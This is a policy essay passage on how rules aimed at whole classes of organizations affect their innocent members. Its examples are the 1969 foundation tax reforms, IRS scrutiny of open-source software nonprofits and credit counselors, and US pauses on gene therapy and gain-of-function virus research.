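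Constitutional law can also give a legislature a reason to use general wording. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without a trial. In 2009, after hidden-camera videos embarrassed ACORN, a network of community organizing groups, the House passed a bill to cut off federal money to ACORN and to any organization that had committed certain offenses, such as filing a fraudulent form with a government agency. Critics pointed out that this wording might also disqualify large defense contractors from government work. The ban that Congress enacted that year instead named ACORN and covered its affiliates and allies. A federal judge held that the ban was a bill of attainder, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2010 because it found that withholding the money was not punishment. Congress can therefore sometimes deny funds to one organization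 by name, but it risks losing in court. It can avoid most of that risk by writing a general rule, which also restricts other organizations.

### What limited the damage

The proposal most dangerous to foundations failed. Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee wanted to limit foundations to a life of 25 years, and the Senate Finance Committee compromised on 40 years of tax exemption. According to its *Summary of H.R. 13270, Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969), after 40 years a grant-making foundation would owe tax like an ordinary taxpayer and its donors would lose their deductions, but all the new restrictions would still apply. A foundation could avoid this by giving its assets away, finding broad public support or running charitable programs itself.

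Senator Walter Mondale led the opposition to the time limit on the Senate floor, and it lost by 69 votes to 15. The Treasury had rejected a time limit in 1965, arguing that Congress could deal with specific abuses directly. The bill did this by December 1969, so senators angry at foundations could vote against the limit and still vote for reform. Foundations had also begun to coordinate their lobbying by then, so the Treasury's argument may not fully explain the defeat.

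The Act also treated *operating foundations* separately. These are private foundations that do charitable work themselves, such as running a museum or a laboratory, instead of mainly making grants. The general payout rule did not apply to them because they had to meet their own spending test, and other foundations could give to them more easily.

This distinction mattered greatly to independent research institutes. On October 7, 1969, the heads of the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Institution of Washington, the Institute for Advanced Study and the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences presented a joint statement, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969). They argued that the House bill covered them by mistake. No one had accused them of the abuses that prompted the bill, and they had never thought of themselves as foundations.

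The problem was the bill's definition, which, like the 1950 restrictions, covered every charity outside a few excepted groups, mainly churches, schools, hospitals and charities with broad public support. A research institute with no regular student body and one large gift from its founder fit none of these groups. It could also fail the House's tests for an operating foundation. One test required it to use substantially more than half of its assets directly in its work, but an endowed institute holds much of its wealth in investments. The other required support from the public and at least five exempt organizations.

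According to the institutes, Brookings would have owed about $200,000 in tax for its latest financial year and would have had to drop four or more small programs or cut back others. Grants from foundations would have become harder to get. The ban on providing facilities to insiders might have stopped trustees from using an institute's library, and a senior government astronomer from using Carnegie's telescopes. Scholars also worried that answering a lawmaker's question about a bill might count as illegal lobbying.

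The Finance Committee began rewriting the bill two days later. The institutes had asked above all to be removed from the category, but they were not. Clotfelter's *Foundations* (1985) lists the groups excluded from the final definition, and independent research institutes are not among them. The final text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969) applied the presumption that new charities face today to both new and existing charities, except churches and very small charities.

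They did get several changes that answered their specific complaints. The committee added a third way to qualify as an operating foundation, for an organization whose endowment would earn no more than its operating costs at an assumed return of 4 percent. An institute with $50 million invested could qualify if it spent at least $2 million a year on its own research. The committee also let grants to other private foundations count toward the giver's payout if the recipient spent the money within a year. Foundations would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor their grants. Nonpartisan research would not count as lobbying, and neither would technical advice that a government body had requested in writing. Versions of all these provisions remain in the tax code.

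The timing and the close match between the institutes' requests and the amendments suggest that the institutes had some influence, although the committee did not say they had persuaded it and other witnesses wanted some of the same changes. The institutes had also offered a usable test, based on what an organization does with its money, which solved for one group the difficulty that had led Congress to treat all foundations alike. The relief was only partial, because operating foundations still owed the investment tax. At the final rate of 4 percent, Brookings would have owed about $107,000.

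### What happened to foundations afterwards

Seven years after the Act, Wadsworth wrote in *Private Foundations and the Tax Reform Act of 1969* that no one really knew its total effects. Clotfelter later collected the available figures, including some from other researchers' studies.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large foundations in a 1979 directory, by decade of creation | 1,272 from the 1950s, 759 from the 1960s | 255 from the 1970s |
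| Foundations obtaining tax exemption each year | 1,209 on average in the 1960s | 1,247 in 1970, 856 in 1974 |
| Payout of all private foundations, as a share of assets | 6.2% in 1962 | 6.3% in 1979 |
| Average payout of 326 large foundations, as a share of assets | 4.2% in 1968 | 6.6% in 1973 |
| Gifts received by those 326, as a share of income | 15.1% in 1968 | 8.3% in 1973 |
| Expenses of those 326, as a share of income | 7.0% in 1968 | 12.2% in 1973 |
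| Total assets of private foundations, in 1972 dollars | $23.0 billion in 1962 | $27.4 billion in 1979 |

The creation of large foundations had already slowed before 1969, so the Act cannot have caused the whole decline. The count for the 1970s is also low because young foundations had had less time to grow large enough to be listed in the directory. Payout can rise as a percentage of assets because stock prices fall, as they did in the early 1970s. Clotfelter concludes that the Act probably raised payout slightly, and that it is impossible to tell from the data whether it reduced the number of new foundations. Some defenders of foundations had predicted that they would die out, but they did not.

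Fishman is more confident that the Act did harm. He reports a sharp fall in new foundations and a rise in closures, and he blames mainly the smaller deduction for appreciated property and the limit on business holdings. Before the Act, 80 percent of gifts of more than $1 million to foundations had consisted of appreciated property, so the smaller deduction affected the most important donors. Lawyers also told clients that foundations had become expensive and risky to run. Foundations recovered after Congress relaxed some of the rules. It cut the minimum payout to 5 percent in 1976 and the investment tax to 2 percent in 1978. The most important change came in 1984, when Congress let donors deduct the full market value of appreciated shares in public companies.

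The payout rule probably placed little burden on foundations that already behaved well. In 1979 foundations with less than $100,000 in assets spent more than three times what the rule required. Those with $10 million or more exceeded the requirement by only 11 percent, so the rule was more likely to constrain them. The tax and the new procedures, by contrast, applied to foundations however well they had behaved. A category-wide rule does less harm to well-behaved organizations when it sets a standard that most members already meet than when it makes everyone pay a charge or prove their innocence.

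The Act also affected which work foundations were willing to support. Whitney Young, who led the National Urban League, told the Senate in 1969 that the Black community saw the bill as an attempt to intimidate foundations. Black organizations had only recently begun to win foundation money, he said, and now Congress was changing the rules. An early 1970s survey by Labovitz, which Clotfelter cites, suggests that some foundations avoided grants to controversial or unusual organizations because they now had to monitor how recipients spent the money. This was overcompliance, since the law did not prohibit these grants. Learning to Give's *Tax Reform Act of 1969* describes a later shift from general support toward grants for specific projects, which it links to foundations hiring professional staff to improve their public image. The people who went without support in these cases usually worked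 for grantee organizations, which had no part in the abuses that Congress had investigated.

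## How a tax agency comes to distrust a class of applicants

The IRS can change how it treats a class of organizations by editing an internal list, and the organizations may not find out for years. Foundations, by contrast, could follow the 1969 bill through public hearings and lobby against it. A few years before 2010, the IRS cracked down on credit counseling agencies, nonprofits that help people repay their debts, where regulators had ample evidence of abuse. From 2010 it singled out nonprofits that produce open-source software, which anyone may use, copy and change for free, but no one has established that a scandal prompted this.

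### The lookout list

Williamson explains that an application for tax exemption goes first to a junior examiner. The examiner approves or refuses it if the rules give a clear answer, and otherwise asks the applicant for more information. If the case still seems doubtful, a tax lawyer in the national office in Washington reviews it.

In 2004, after several applications arrived with identical information, the IRS began giving examiners a list of things to watch for. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, describes the list's history in *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017). The list had 25 entries at first and 184 by 2007, on matters such as possible fraud and links to terrorism. Officials cut it to 16 active entries in January 2010 and moved it into a new document, the "be on the lookout" list,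 that August.

One entry from 2010, reproduced in Techdirt's *IRS Targeted Open Source Groups Seeking Non-Profit Status* (2013), concerned open-source software. The IRS warned examiners that the members of these groups were usually "the for-profit business or for-profit support technicians" of the software. It had "no specific guidance at this point", so it told them to pass any such case to their managers.

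Williamson calls the description a gross caricature of open-source nonprofits. The entry also covered applicants for 501(c)(6) status, whose members are supposed to be businesses, so the description was an odd reason to suspect them.

A group of three or four agents reviewed every open-source application and decided what to tell the examiners. The IRS sent many applicants several rounds of questions about commercial uses of their software. It also asked whether they would change their licenses to forbid for-profit use, which would have meant giving up open source as its supporters define it. Williamson estimates that the average wait was about nine months before 2010 and perhaps two or three years afterwards. Waiting times rose for all kinds of applicants in this period, so the list was not the only cause of the delay.

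### Refusals and reversals

The Yorba Foundation made free desktop programs for the Linux operating system. In June 2010 the IRS asked Yorba how it differed from a commercial software company, apart from giving its software away. According to the digital rights group EFF, Yorba heard nothing from October 2011 until the IRS refused its application in 2014, more than four years after it applied.

The IRS based its refusal on a strict reading of "exclusively". A 501(c)(3) organization must operate exclusively for the purposes listed in the tax code, and the Supreme Court held in 1945 that a single substantial purpose of another kind disqualifies it, regardless of the good it does. Yorba's licenses let anyone use its software for any purpose. Some users might be businesses or political campaigns, and the IRS concluded that serving them was a substantial purpose outside the permitted list. It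 also rejected the arguments that publishing source code educates people and that free software is a public work, like a park or a bridge.

Applicants who challenged the IRS sometimes won. The agency told the OpenStack Foundation, a trade association, that it would refuse the foundation's application, but relented after the foundation protested. Brave New Software, which develops tools for getting around censorship, also won approval after protesting. The group now called the OSET Institute, which develops auditable voting software, won a similar reversal after seven years and more than $100,000 in legal fees. Its founders drew on their retirement accounts to keep it going. An applicant without savings or patient lawyers would probably have given up, even with an equally good case.

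Between 2010 and 2014 the IRS tended to approve groups whose software served a traditional charitable field. It approved OpenMRS, which makes a medical records system used especially in developing countries, and the Sahana Software Foundation, whose software supports disaster relief. It mostly refused charity status to groups that made general-purpose software, although it had approved many such groups before 2010 and had not announced a change of policy. Some of its decisions are hard to reconcile, as these comparisons from Williamson's account show.

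| Type of software | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Office tools | Apereo Foundation, which supports a calendar system and other software for educational institutions | BigBlueButton, which makes web conferencing software |
| Private or uncensored communication | Calyx Institute, Brave New Software and Internet Security Research Group, as charities | LEAP Encryption Access Project, as a social welfare organization |
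| Engineering and technical education | Open Source Geospatial Foundation, as a social welfare organization | OpenFOAM Foundation, as a charity |

Some of these groups applied for different kinds of exemption, which may explain part of the inconsistency. Williamson suspects that the quality of the application and the examiner's attitude also mattered.

### No known trigger

Williamson asked a member of the reviewing group why the IRS had singled out open-source software. The agent said he did not know, but guessed that an audit of one existing organization had raised doubts about the others. If he was right, one organization's problems led the IRS to distrust a whole class. But nobody has identified the audit, and the agent's guess is very weak evidence.

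The agent also suggested that applications from open-source groups had increased. The IRS gave the same explanation for its scrutiny of conservative groups, but in that case it was false, because the scrutiny had begun before the increase. EFF also mentions a magazine reader's theory that the suspicion dated from disputes in the 1970s and 1980s over whether computer users' clubs counted as nonprofits.

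The name of another entry, "ACORN Successors," makes its origin plain. Congress had cut off ACORN's federal money in 2009 after the hidden-camera videos. The entry was one of the 17 criteria that TIGTA examined in 2017, out of 259 that the IRS may have used since 2004. The same list also included an entry whose origin even the agents applying it could not explain.

### How a scandal at the IRS ended the list

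In May 2013 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported that the IRS had picked out applications using a list of names, such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots", and policy positions, instead of looking for signs that a group was involved in election campaigns. Congress held several hearings, and the director of the exempt organizations division had to resign. The IRS abolished the list that June. A bipartisan Senate investigation later found that most of the political groups affected were conservative, but that some left-leaning groups had also faced long delays and intrusive questions.

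Open-source groups thus benefited from a scandal about other organizations. The IRS gave the second stage of review to its chief counsel's lawyers and shifted some of its attention from new applications to the annual returns of existing nonprofits. It also introduced a shorter application form for small organizations. Williamson thinks the list was probably a shortcut for an understaffed and badly managed division, and he expected the worst to be over for open-source groups.

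### The denials continued

He was too hopeful, because the reasoning used to refuse Yorba outlasted the list. The IRS has repeatedly published refusals of open-source groups since then, including *Determination Letter 201505040* (2015), about a maker of media tools; *Determination Letter 201717048* (2017); *Determination Letter 202221009* (2022), about a worker cooperative; and *Determination Letter 202607023* (2026).

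The 2026 letter, published in February, went to a group that made free tools for modifying mobile apps. The IRS held that providing open-source software "for anyone to use for any purpose" was a substantial nonexempt purpose. It also objected that the group's founding document described its purposes too broadly, a defect any kind of applicant might have.

In a 2014 letter, the IRS objected that people could use Yorba's software for commercial, recreational or personal purposes, including campaigning and lobbying. The IRS (2025) gave almost the same list of uses when it refused a group developing a tool for getting around internet censorship. Brave New Software had won approval for similar work about a decade earlier.

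The IRS may have become stricter. In 2025 it refused trade association status to a group that promoted open-source blockchain software, as the tax lawyer Gniady describes in *IRS Continues to Close Open-Source Software Out of Tax-Exempt Universe*. The IRS found that the group could benefit many kinds of business, whereas a trade association must serve a particular line of business. An open-source group can therefore fail to qualify as a charity because businesses benefit from its software, and as a trade association because too many kinds of business do.

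The published letters cover only refusals, so they do not show what share of open-source applicants the IRS approves. No court has tested the reasoning either. An applicant who wants to sue must first protest to the IRS within 30 days, and the 2026 applicant did not protest. OpenStack and Brave New Software succeeded, which suggests that at least some of those who gave up could have won.

### Was the IRS right?

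The IRS had good reason to be careful. Even Williamson, who advised groups that the IRS refused, concedes this. Some companies tried to run their software development as a charity while selling services through a related business. Others set up trade associations to do work that companies ordinarily do for profit. Many applicants assumed that giving software away was enough to qualify, and some wrote their applications without a lawyer.

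The published letters contain specific warning signs. In *Determination Letter 201505041* (2015), the IRS refused a group that promoted a media player. The group's directors owned the code, and some of them also sold consulting services. In *Determination Letter 202405013* (2024), the applicant raised donations for an operating system, but a related for-profit company owned the copyrights. The applicant in *Determination Letter 202530014* (2025) planned to buy support for its software from a company its founder controlled. An examiner ought to question arrangements like these in any nonprofit, whether or not it writes software.

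In the last two cases, however, the IRS also relied on the broader argument that unrestricted software is not charitable. Taken literally, that argument would disqualify the groups the IRS had approved for medical and disaster software, because an open-source license lets anyone use those programs too. *More 501(c)(3) Rejections*, a commentary on two refusals in 2021, offers a narrower reading, under which a group that gives its software to everyone must explain what is charitable about that software. This reading fits most of the decisions from 2010 to 2014, but it makes the refusal of the anti-censorship tool harder to explain, since the tool's main users would be people living under censorship.

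The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey argues in Bloomberg Tax's *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* (2025) that the IRS applies a stricter standard to code than to other work. A charity can publish free textbooks even though a commercial tutoring company may download them. Leahey suggests limiting exemption to groups that use licenses such as the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. This limit would stop a company from turning a charity's code into a closed product. It would not address the IRS's objection to unrestricted use, because the company could still use the software for free.

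The IRS is probably right that giving away code is not enough to make an organization charitable, since the main beneficiaries may be companies that would otherwise have paid for it. But it has never published a general standard, which makes it hard for honest groups to adapt. Gniady notes that tax lawyers have to infer the standard from heavily redacted letters that do not count as precedent.

These letters cite a 1968 IRS ruling that an organization testing drugs for pharmaceutical companies was not "testing for public safety", because the work mainly served the manufacturers. A nonprofit that tests AI models for their developers could face the same argument, particularly if the developers pay for the tests.

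### Credit counseling: a category with real abuse

Credit counselors teach people to manage money and often arrange *debt management plans*, in which creditors accept easier terms, such as a lower interest rate. Creditors commonly pay the counseling agency for arranging a plan. In 1969 the IRS granted charitable status to an agency that counseled poor people for free. In 1978 a federal court extended that status to agencies that served anyone and charged a small fee of $10 a month for a plan, waived in cases of hardship. The court stressed that plans took up only about 12 percent of the counselors' time.

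Later agencies had strong reasons to seek charity status, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Technical Explanation of H.R. 4, the "Pension Protection Act of 2006"* (2006). A federal law in force since 1997 bars credit repair companies from misleading customers or collecting fees in advance, but it exempts 501(c)(3) organizations. California's rules for the industry had a similar exemption. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, generally has no authority over genuine nonprofits.

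The number of agencies grew from about 200 in 1990 to more than 1,000 in 2002. Between 1994 and late 2003, 1,215 of them applied for 501(c)(3) status, 810 of them from 2000 to 2003. The IRS approved more than 850. Few applied for 501(c)(4) status, which generally does not exempt an organization from the consumer laws. This supports the suspicion that many agencies sought 501(c)(3) status to avoid those laws, although it has other attractions, such as tax-deductible donations.

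The people who control a nonprofit can have it hire a company they own. If a counseling agency charges fees and pays its founder's company generously to process clients' payments, the founder makes a profit even though the agency reports none. For this reason, the FTC can act against a nominal nonprofit that is merely an instrument of a for-profit company or runs a joint enterprise with one.

The best-known case was AmeriDebt. According to Colbert's *The Crackdown On Credit Counseling*, the FTC accused it in 2003 of posing as a nonprofit and tricking customers into paying more than $170 million in hidden fees. The IRS filed a $15 million claim against it the next year, and it closed in 2005 as part of a settlement with the FTC. State attorneys general, other federal agencies and the press had also been sending the IRS complaints about the industry as the number of approved credit counseling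 agencies grew, so AmeriDebt was not the only trigger for the crackdown that followed.

### Audits and a new law

The IRS selected 63 agencies for audit. By May 2006 it had finished 41 audits, covering more than 40 percent of the industry's revenue, and every one had ended in the loss or proposed loss of tax exemption. This is strong evidence of widespread abuse, measured by revenue. But the 41 agencies were less than 5 percent of the 872 then active, and the IRS had complaints from across the industry to guide it, so we can infer little from the result about a typical small agency.

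The industry looks more mixed in later figures. When Colbert wrote, after the 2007 financial year, the IRS had examined or was examining more than 250 agencies and had revoked or proposed to revoke the exemptions of 50, about a fifth. Unfinished examinations could still have raised that share.

Congress responded in August 2006 with section 501(q) of the tax code, which applies to any tax-exempt organization with credit counseling as a substantial purpose. Its main requirements, as the Joint Committee on Taxation sets them out, concern how an agency behaves and who controls it:

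- It must fit its advice to each client's circumstances.
- It may not turn away clients because they cannot pay, or because they do not want or qualify for a debt management plan.
- It must charge reasonable fees and waive them for clients who cannot pay.
- People who represent the public must control its board. Employees and others who profit from the agency may hold at most 20 percent of the votes, or 49 percent if creditors whose only benefit is repayment are included.
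- It may not lend to clients at interest or for a fee.
- It may not pay for referrals of clients or accept payment for referring them to a plan provider.
- It generally may not own more than 35 percent of a company that lends money, repairs credit or runs debt management plans.

An agency with 501(c)(3) status also may not ask clients for donations while serving them. Congress limited the share of such an agency's revenue that can come from creditors' payments for debt management plans. New agencies had to stay within 50 percent immediately. The IRS's *Credit Counseling Organizations* (2011) gives the schedule for existing agencies, whose limit fell from 80 percent in 2008 to 70, 60 and finally 50 percent in 2011.

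An agency that received $700,000 from creditors and $300,000 from other sources would have complied with the limit in 2009. By 2011 it would have needed to raise its other income to $700,000, give up $400,000 from creditors, or do some of each.

### What happened to honest agencies

Most of section 501(q) requires little change from an agency that already treated its clients well, but even an honest agency could exceed the limit on creditors' payments if it were financed like the charity that the IRS approved in 1969, which got most of its money from creditors. Clients' fees do not count toward the limit, so an agency could comply by charging its clients more. The law also covers organizations that offer no debt management plans. They have no creditor payments to limit, but they must still meet the requirements for boards and fees.

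The number of agencies may have fallen by 59 percent, from 872 in late 2003 to the 357 that the IRS identified as claiming tax exemption in 2006, but the two counts may have used different definitions. Revocations would explain little of a drop of 515 agencies, because the IRS had revoked or proposed to revoke the exemptions of only about 50. The others may have merged, closed for business reasons or left because of the scrutiny, and the figures do not show how many of them were honest.

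Maryland and Idaho required credit counselors to be tax-exempt, so an agency that lost its exemption there had to hand its clients to a competitor. Mark Guimond, who led a trade association for credit counseling and debt management companies, told Colbert that this reduced competition and that charity status was a poor guide to quality. Bill Binzel of the National Foundation for Credit Counseling, whose members must all be 501(c)(3) organizations, thought the status showed that an agency followed strict rules. Both men were defending their own members, but Guimond's point about quality is still persuasive, since AmeriDebt had used its supposed nonprofit status to win customers' trust.

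Agencies that survived gained a new source of clients in October 2005, when most people began to need counseling from an approved nonprofit agency before they could file for bankruptcy. Staman (2006), in *Credit Counseling Requirements Under the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act*, explains that approval required an independent board, trained counselors who earned no commission, and an annual audit of the accounts holding clients' money. Approval lasted six months at first and then had to be renewed each year. Congress thus tightened the rules for the category while reserving a market for agencies that could demonstrate good conduct.

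### Screening by keyword and by conduct

IRS examiners assessed credit counseling agencies with a checklist, the Core Analysis Tool, which listed acceptable and unacceptable features of counseling sessions, staff training and advertising. The main question was whether an agency tried to improve clients' understanding of their finances or mainly signed them up for debt management plans. The IRS sent a questionnaire to agencies outside the first audits. Depending on what the IRS found, an agency might get a letter of approval, a warning, an agreement to correct its faults or a full examination.

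The open-source entry gave examiners a phrase to look for but no way to clear an applicant. Suppose 100 applications mention open source, and in 10 of them a founder's company stands to profit. Flagging the phrase sends all 100 to a manager. If examiners instead ask every applicant who owns the software and whom the organization will pay, they can find most of the 10 and let the other 90 proceed. They can also find the same arrangement in applications that don't mention open source, such as one from a museum.

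Keywords can legitimately be used to send similar applications to the same people, which can make decisions more consistent. That was the original purpose of the list. The credit counseling campaign also began with a category, since the IRS sent its questionnaire to counseling agencies. Keywords do harm when membership of the category also counts against an applicant, or when officials use a keyword to hold applications without knowing what they need to find out. In a response to the IRS published in Tax Notes' *TIGTA Releases Report on IRS Mishandling of EO Applications of Conservative Groups*, the inspector general said that he objected to the selection criteria, not to careful review, which he thought every application should receive. Keywords are also easy to use against political opponents, a current concern while a House committee is investigating how some nonprofits get their money.

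Screening by conduct is slower and needs more staff. It also works poorly on new organizations, which have no record to examine. The IRS approved hundreds of credit counselors based on their applications and learned how the largest ones operated only when it audited them years later. For a new applicant, the closest substitute is to ask who controls it, who will be paid and who owns what it produces. The IRS asked the open-source groups such questions, and the answers alone gave it grounds to challenge the applicant that planned to hire its founder's company.

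## How incidents lead to pauses on whole fields of biological research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, halted experiments at laboratories across the country in October 2014 and again in the summer of 2025. Neither pause needed a new law, because scientists accept a funder's conditions when they take its money. A funder can stop a field by withholding new grants or suspending existing ones, but it has little power over privately funded laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial no matter who pays for it, because nobody may test an experimental drug on people in the United States without its permission.

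A pause lets officials act before they have decided on a permanent rule, which makes sense when they fear an irreversible accident. But once the dangerous work has stopped, officials have less reason to hurry that decision, and researchers who did nothing wrong keep waiting.

### A moratorium without misconduct

The best-known pause in biology began as a precaution, not as a response to misconduct. By 1974 scientists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Berg's group asked only for caution with other animal DNA.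 No one had been hurt, but scientists didn't know what the new bacteria might do if they escaped.

Scientists largely complied, although the letter had no legal force. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. The NIH issued guidelines based on this principle in 1976, requiring stricter containment for more dangerous experiments and banning a few. It relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research".

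The pause stayed short and precise partly because Berg and his colleagues understood the experiments well enough to describe the worrying ones narrowly, and partly because it held up their own research. But the arrangement also left scientists judging the risks of their own work, which is harder to defend once somebody has broken the rules.

### Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a gene for a liver enzyme. He had a mild form of an inherited disorder and controlled it with diet and drugs. FDA inspectors found that the researchers had treated him even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. The researchers had also failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and their consent form did not mention that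 monkeys had died in related experiments. The director of the university's gene therapy institute had founded a company with an interest in the research.

Jesse Gelsinger died in September 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all of the institute's gene therapy trials, including those for other diseases. The other trials shared managers and procedures with the one that killed Gelsinger, so the FDA had good reason to doubt them too. The university ended the institute's human trials that May.

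In March 2000 the FDA and the NIH required gene therapy sponsors across the field to submit plans for monitoring their trials, but the FDA let gene therapy continue elsewhere. By then the NIH had learned that researchers running similar trials at other institutions had also failed to report most serious side effects to it on time. The requirement therefore addressed a common failure in the field, and it gave careful sponsors some extra paperwork. A national halt would have been much harder on patients, and better monitoring could deal with the problem the inspectors had found.

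### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

*Gain-of-function* research gives a biological agent a new or stronger ability. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious. Flu viruses mutate constantly, and two mutations found in separate samples could one day occur in the same virus. A scientist who builds a virus with both mutations in a laboratory can learn whether it survives and spreads, and health officials can then look for it in nature.

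Two laboratories produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Until then, H5N1 had killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. A federal advisory board asked the researchers not to publish while it considered whether terrorists could use the details. In early 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the pause lasted about a year.

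The government's own funding pause came after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu in 2014. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* confirms that the pause was a response to these lapses, although a separate policy on dangerous research issued that year was not. University virologists lost funding because of accidents at laboratories where they did not work, and one of those accidents involved anthrax bacteria, which the pause did not cover.

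The U.S. Government (2014) announced a narrow pause on October 17. Agencies would release no new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses deadlier in mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. MERS and SARS are serious respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Work in progress under government contracts had to stop, while the government asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause applied to every federal agency, so researchers could not turn to a different one for funding.

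In answers published in November, the U.S. Government (2014) said the pause did not cover computer modeling, work on isolated genes, or tests of natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. Officials chose influenza, SARS and MERS for the pause because these viruses spread easily through the air and could cause a pandemic.

### Who got out, and when

The NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. It sent letters asking the scientists in charge to assess whether the terms applied, then discussed individual experiments with them. Some letters were too broad. KCUR (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the advisory board that her letter had ordered her to stop tracking flu viruses already in circulation. According to the November answers, such surveillance should normally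 continue.

The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project by deciding in writing that it was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. This was a demanding test, because a project could be necessary without being urgent. By mid-December, two months into the pause, the NIH had already let five MERS studies and two flu studies continue, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). The MERS studies involved a mouse model, which scientists use to test drugs and vaccines before trying them on people.

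NIH director Francis Collins later put the final count at 21 paused projects, 10 of which eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. If the seven studies released in December 2014 were among those 10, most of the exemptions came in the first two months of the pause. The other 11 projects had to wait out the pause or find another way to do the work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two H5N1 studies, kept looking for mutations that help bird flu adapt to mammals, but used a system without live virus.

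### Why a one-year pause took three

The government had planned to finish in less than a year, with six months for expert advice and three for writing a policy. The advisory board alone took about 20 months. It commissioned a 1,000-page risk assessment and finished its recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The White House took another seven months to issue guidance, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, took eleven more to turn it into a framework for its own grants. The NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, after 38 months.

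The framework replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. It applied to enhanced *potential pandemic pathogens*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives the definition, under which a pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. The framework covered only pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and left out those found in nature. A department-level panel then judged each proposal by eight criteria:

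- Independent experts had found it scientifically sound.
- The pathogen it would create was a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- Its potential benefits justified its risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
- The researchers and their laboratory could do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident.
- They would communicate the results responsibly.
- The form of funding allowed continuing federal oversight.
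- The work was ethically justifiable.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that a scientist could always meet the fourth criterion by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment can answer, such as whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright objected that the third criterion did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the panel but would have liked to see it working before the pause ended. Collins thought the change was not particularly significant, since the NIH had been reviewing projects one by one all along.

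### The case for stopping innocent laboratories

Pausing work at careful laboratories is easier to defend than restricting careful foundations, because one laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, even though it would cause no pandemic in almost every year. Fifty such laboratories would together have a more than 99 percent chance of getting through a year without causing one. A clean safety record is therefore very weak evidence that such work is safe enough. These numbers are invented, and experts disagree widely about the real ones.

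The accidents of 2014 were relevant evidence, even though they did not involve the experiments that the government paused, because they suggested that safety fell short even at the most respected laboratories. Lipsitch worried more about people than equipment. A worker can catch a virus without noticing and then walk out of the building, however well the air filters work. Every laboratory employs people, so a mistake at a federal laboratory is some evidence about the chance of a mistake at a university. The government therefore paused the experiments in which a mistake would do the most damage.

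Scientists who defended the research could accept all of this. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, argued that dangerous strains will evolve naturally whether or not anyone studies them, so stopping the research carries its own risk. Lipsitch replied that the experiments had done "almost nothing" to improve preparedness. They disagree mainly about the research's benefits, and neither the accidents nor the pause could settle that question. Given that uncertainty, a pause limited to three viruses with some early exemptions was reasonable. Its length is harder to justify, because officials spent most of its last 18 months turning finished advice into policy.

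### Gene-edited babies and the moratorium that never came

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways of preventing the father from passing on the virus. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and it sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

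In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal Nature for a global moratorium on editing eggs, sperm or embryos to produce children. They suggested that it last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself. The proposal exempted laboratory research that stopped short of a pregnancy and treatments that change cells in a patient's body without affecting future children. The safety case for a moratorium was strong, because an editing error could pass to later generations and the children cannot consent.

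Other scientists opposed a moratorium without defending what He had done. George Daley, Robin Lovell-Badge and Julie Steffann argued in the New England Journal of Medicine for defining a responsible path to clinical use, with standards that researchers would have to meet. A moratorium might not have stopped He, who had already ignored the existing standards. Governments never adopted a global moratorium.

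China changed its law in 2021. Since January of that year, its civil code has required research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, health and ethics. Since March, it has also been a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The criminal provision covers only implantation, so it does not restrict most laboratory research.

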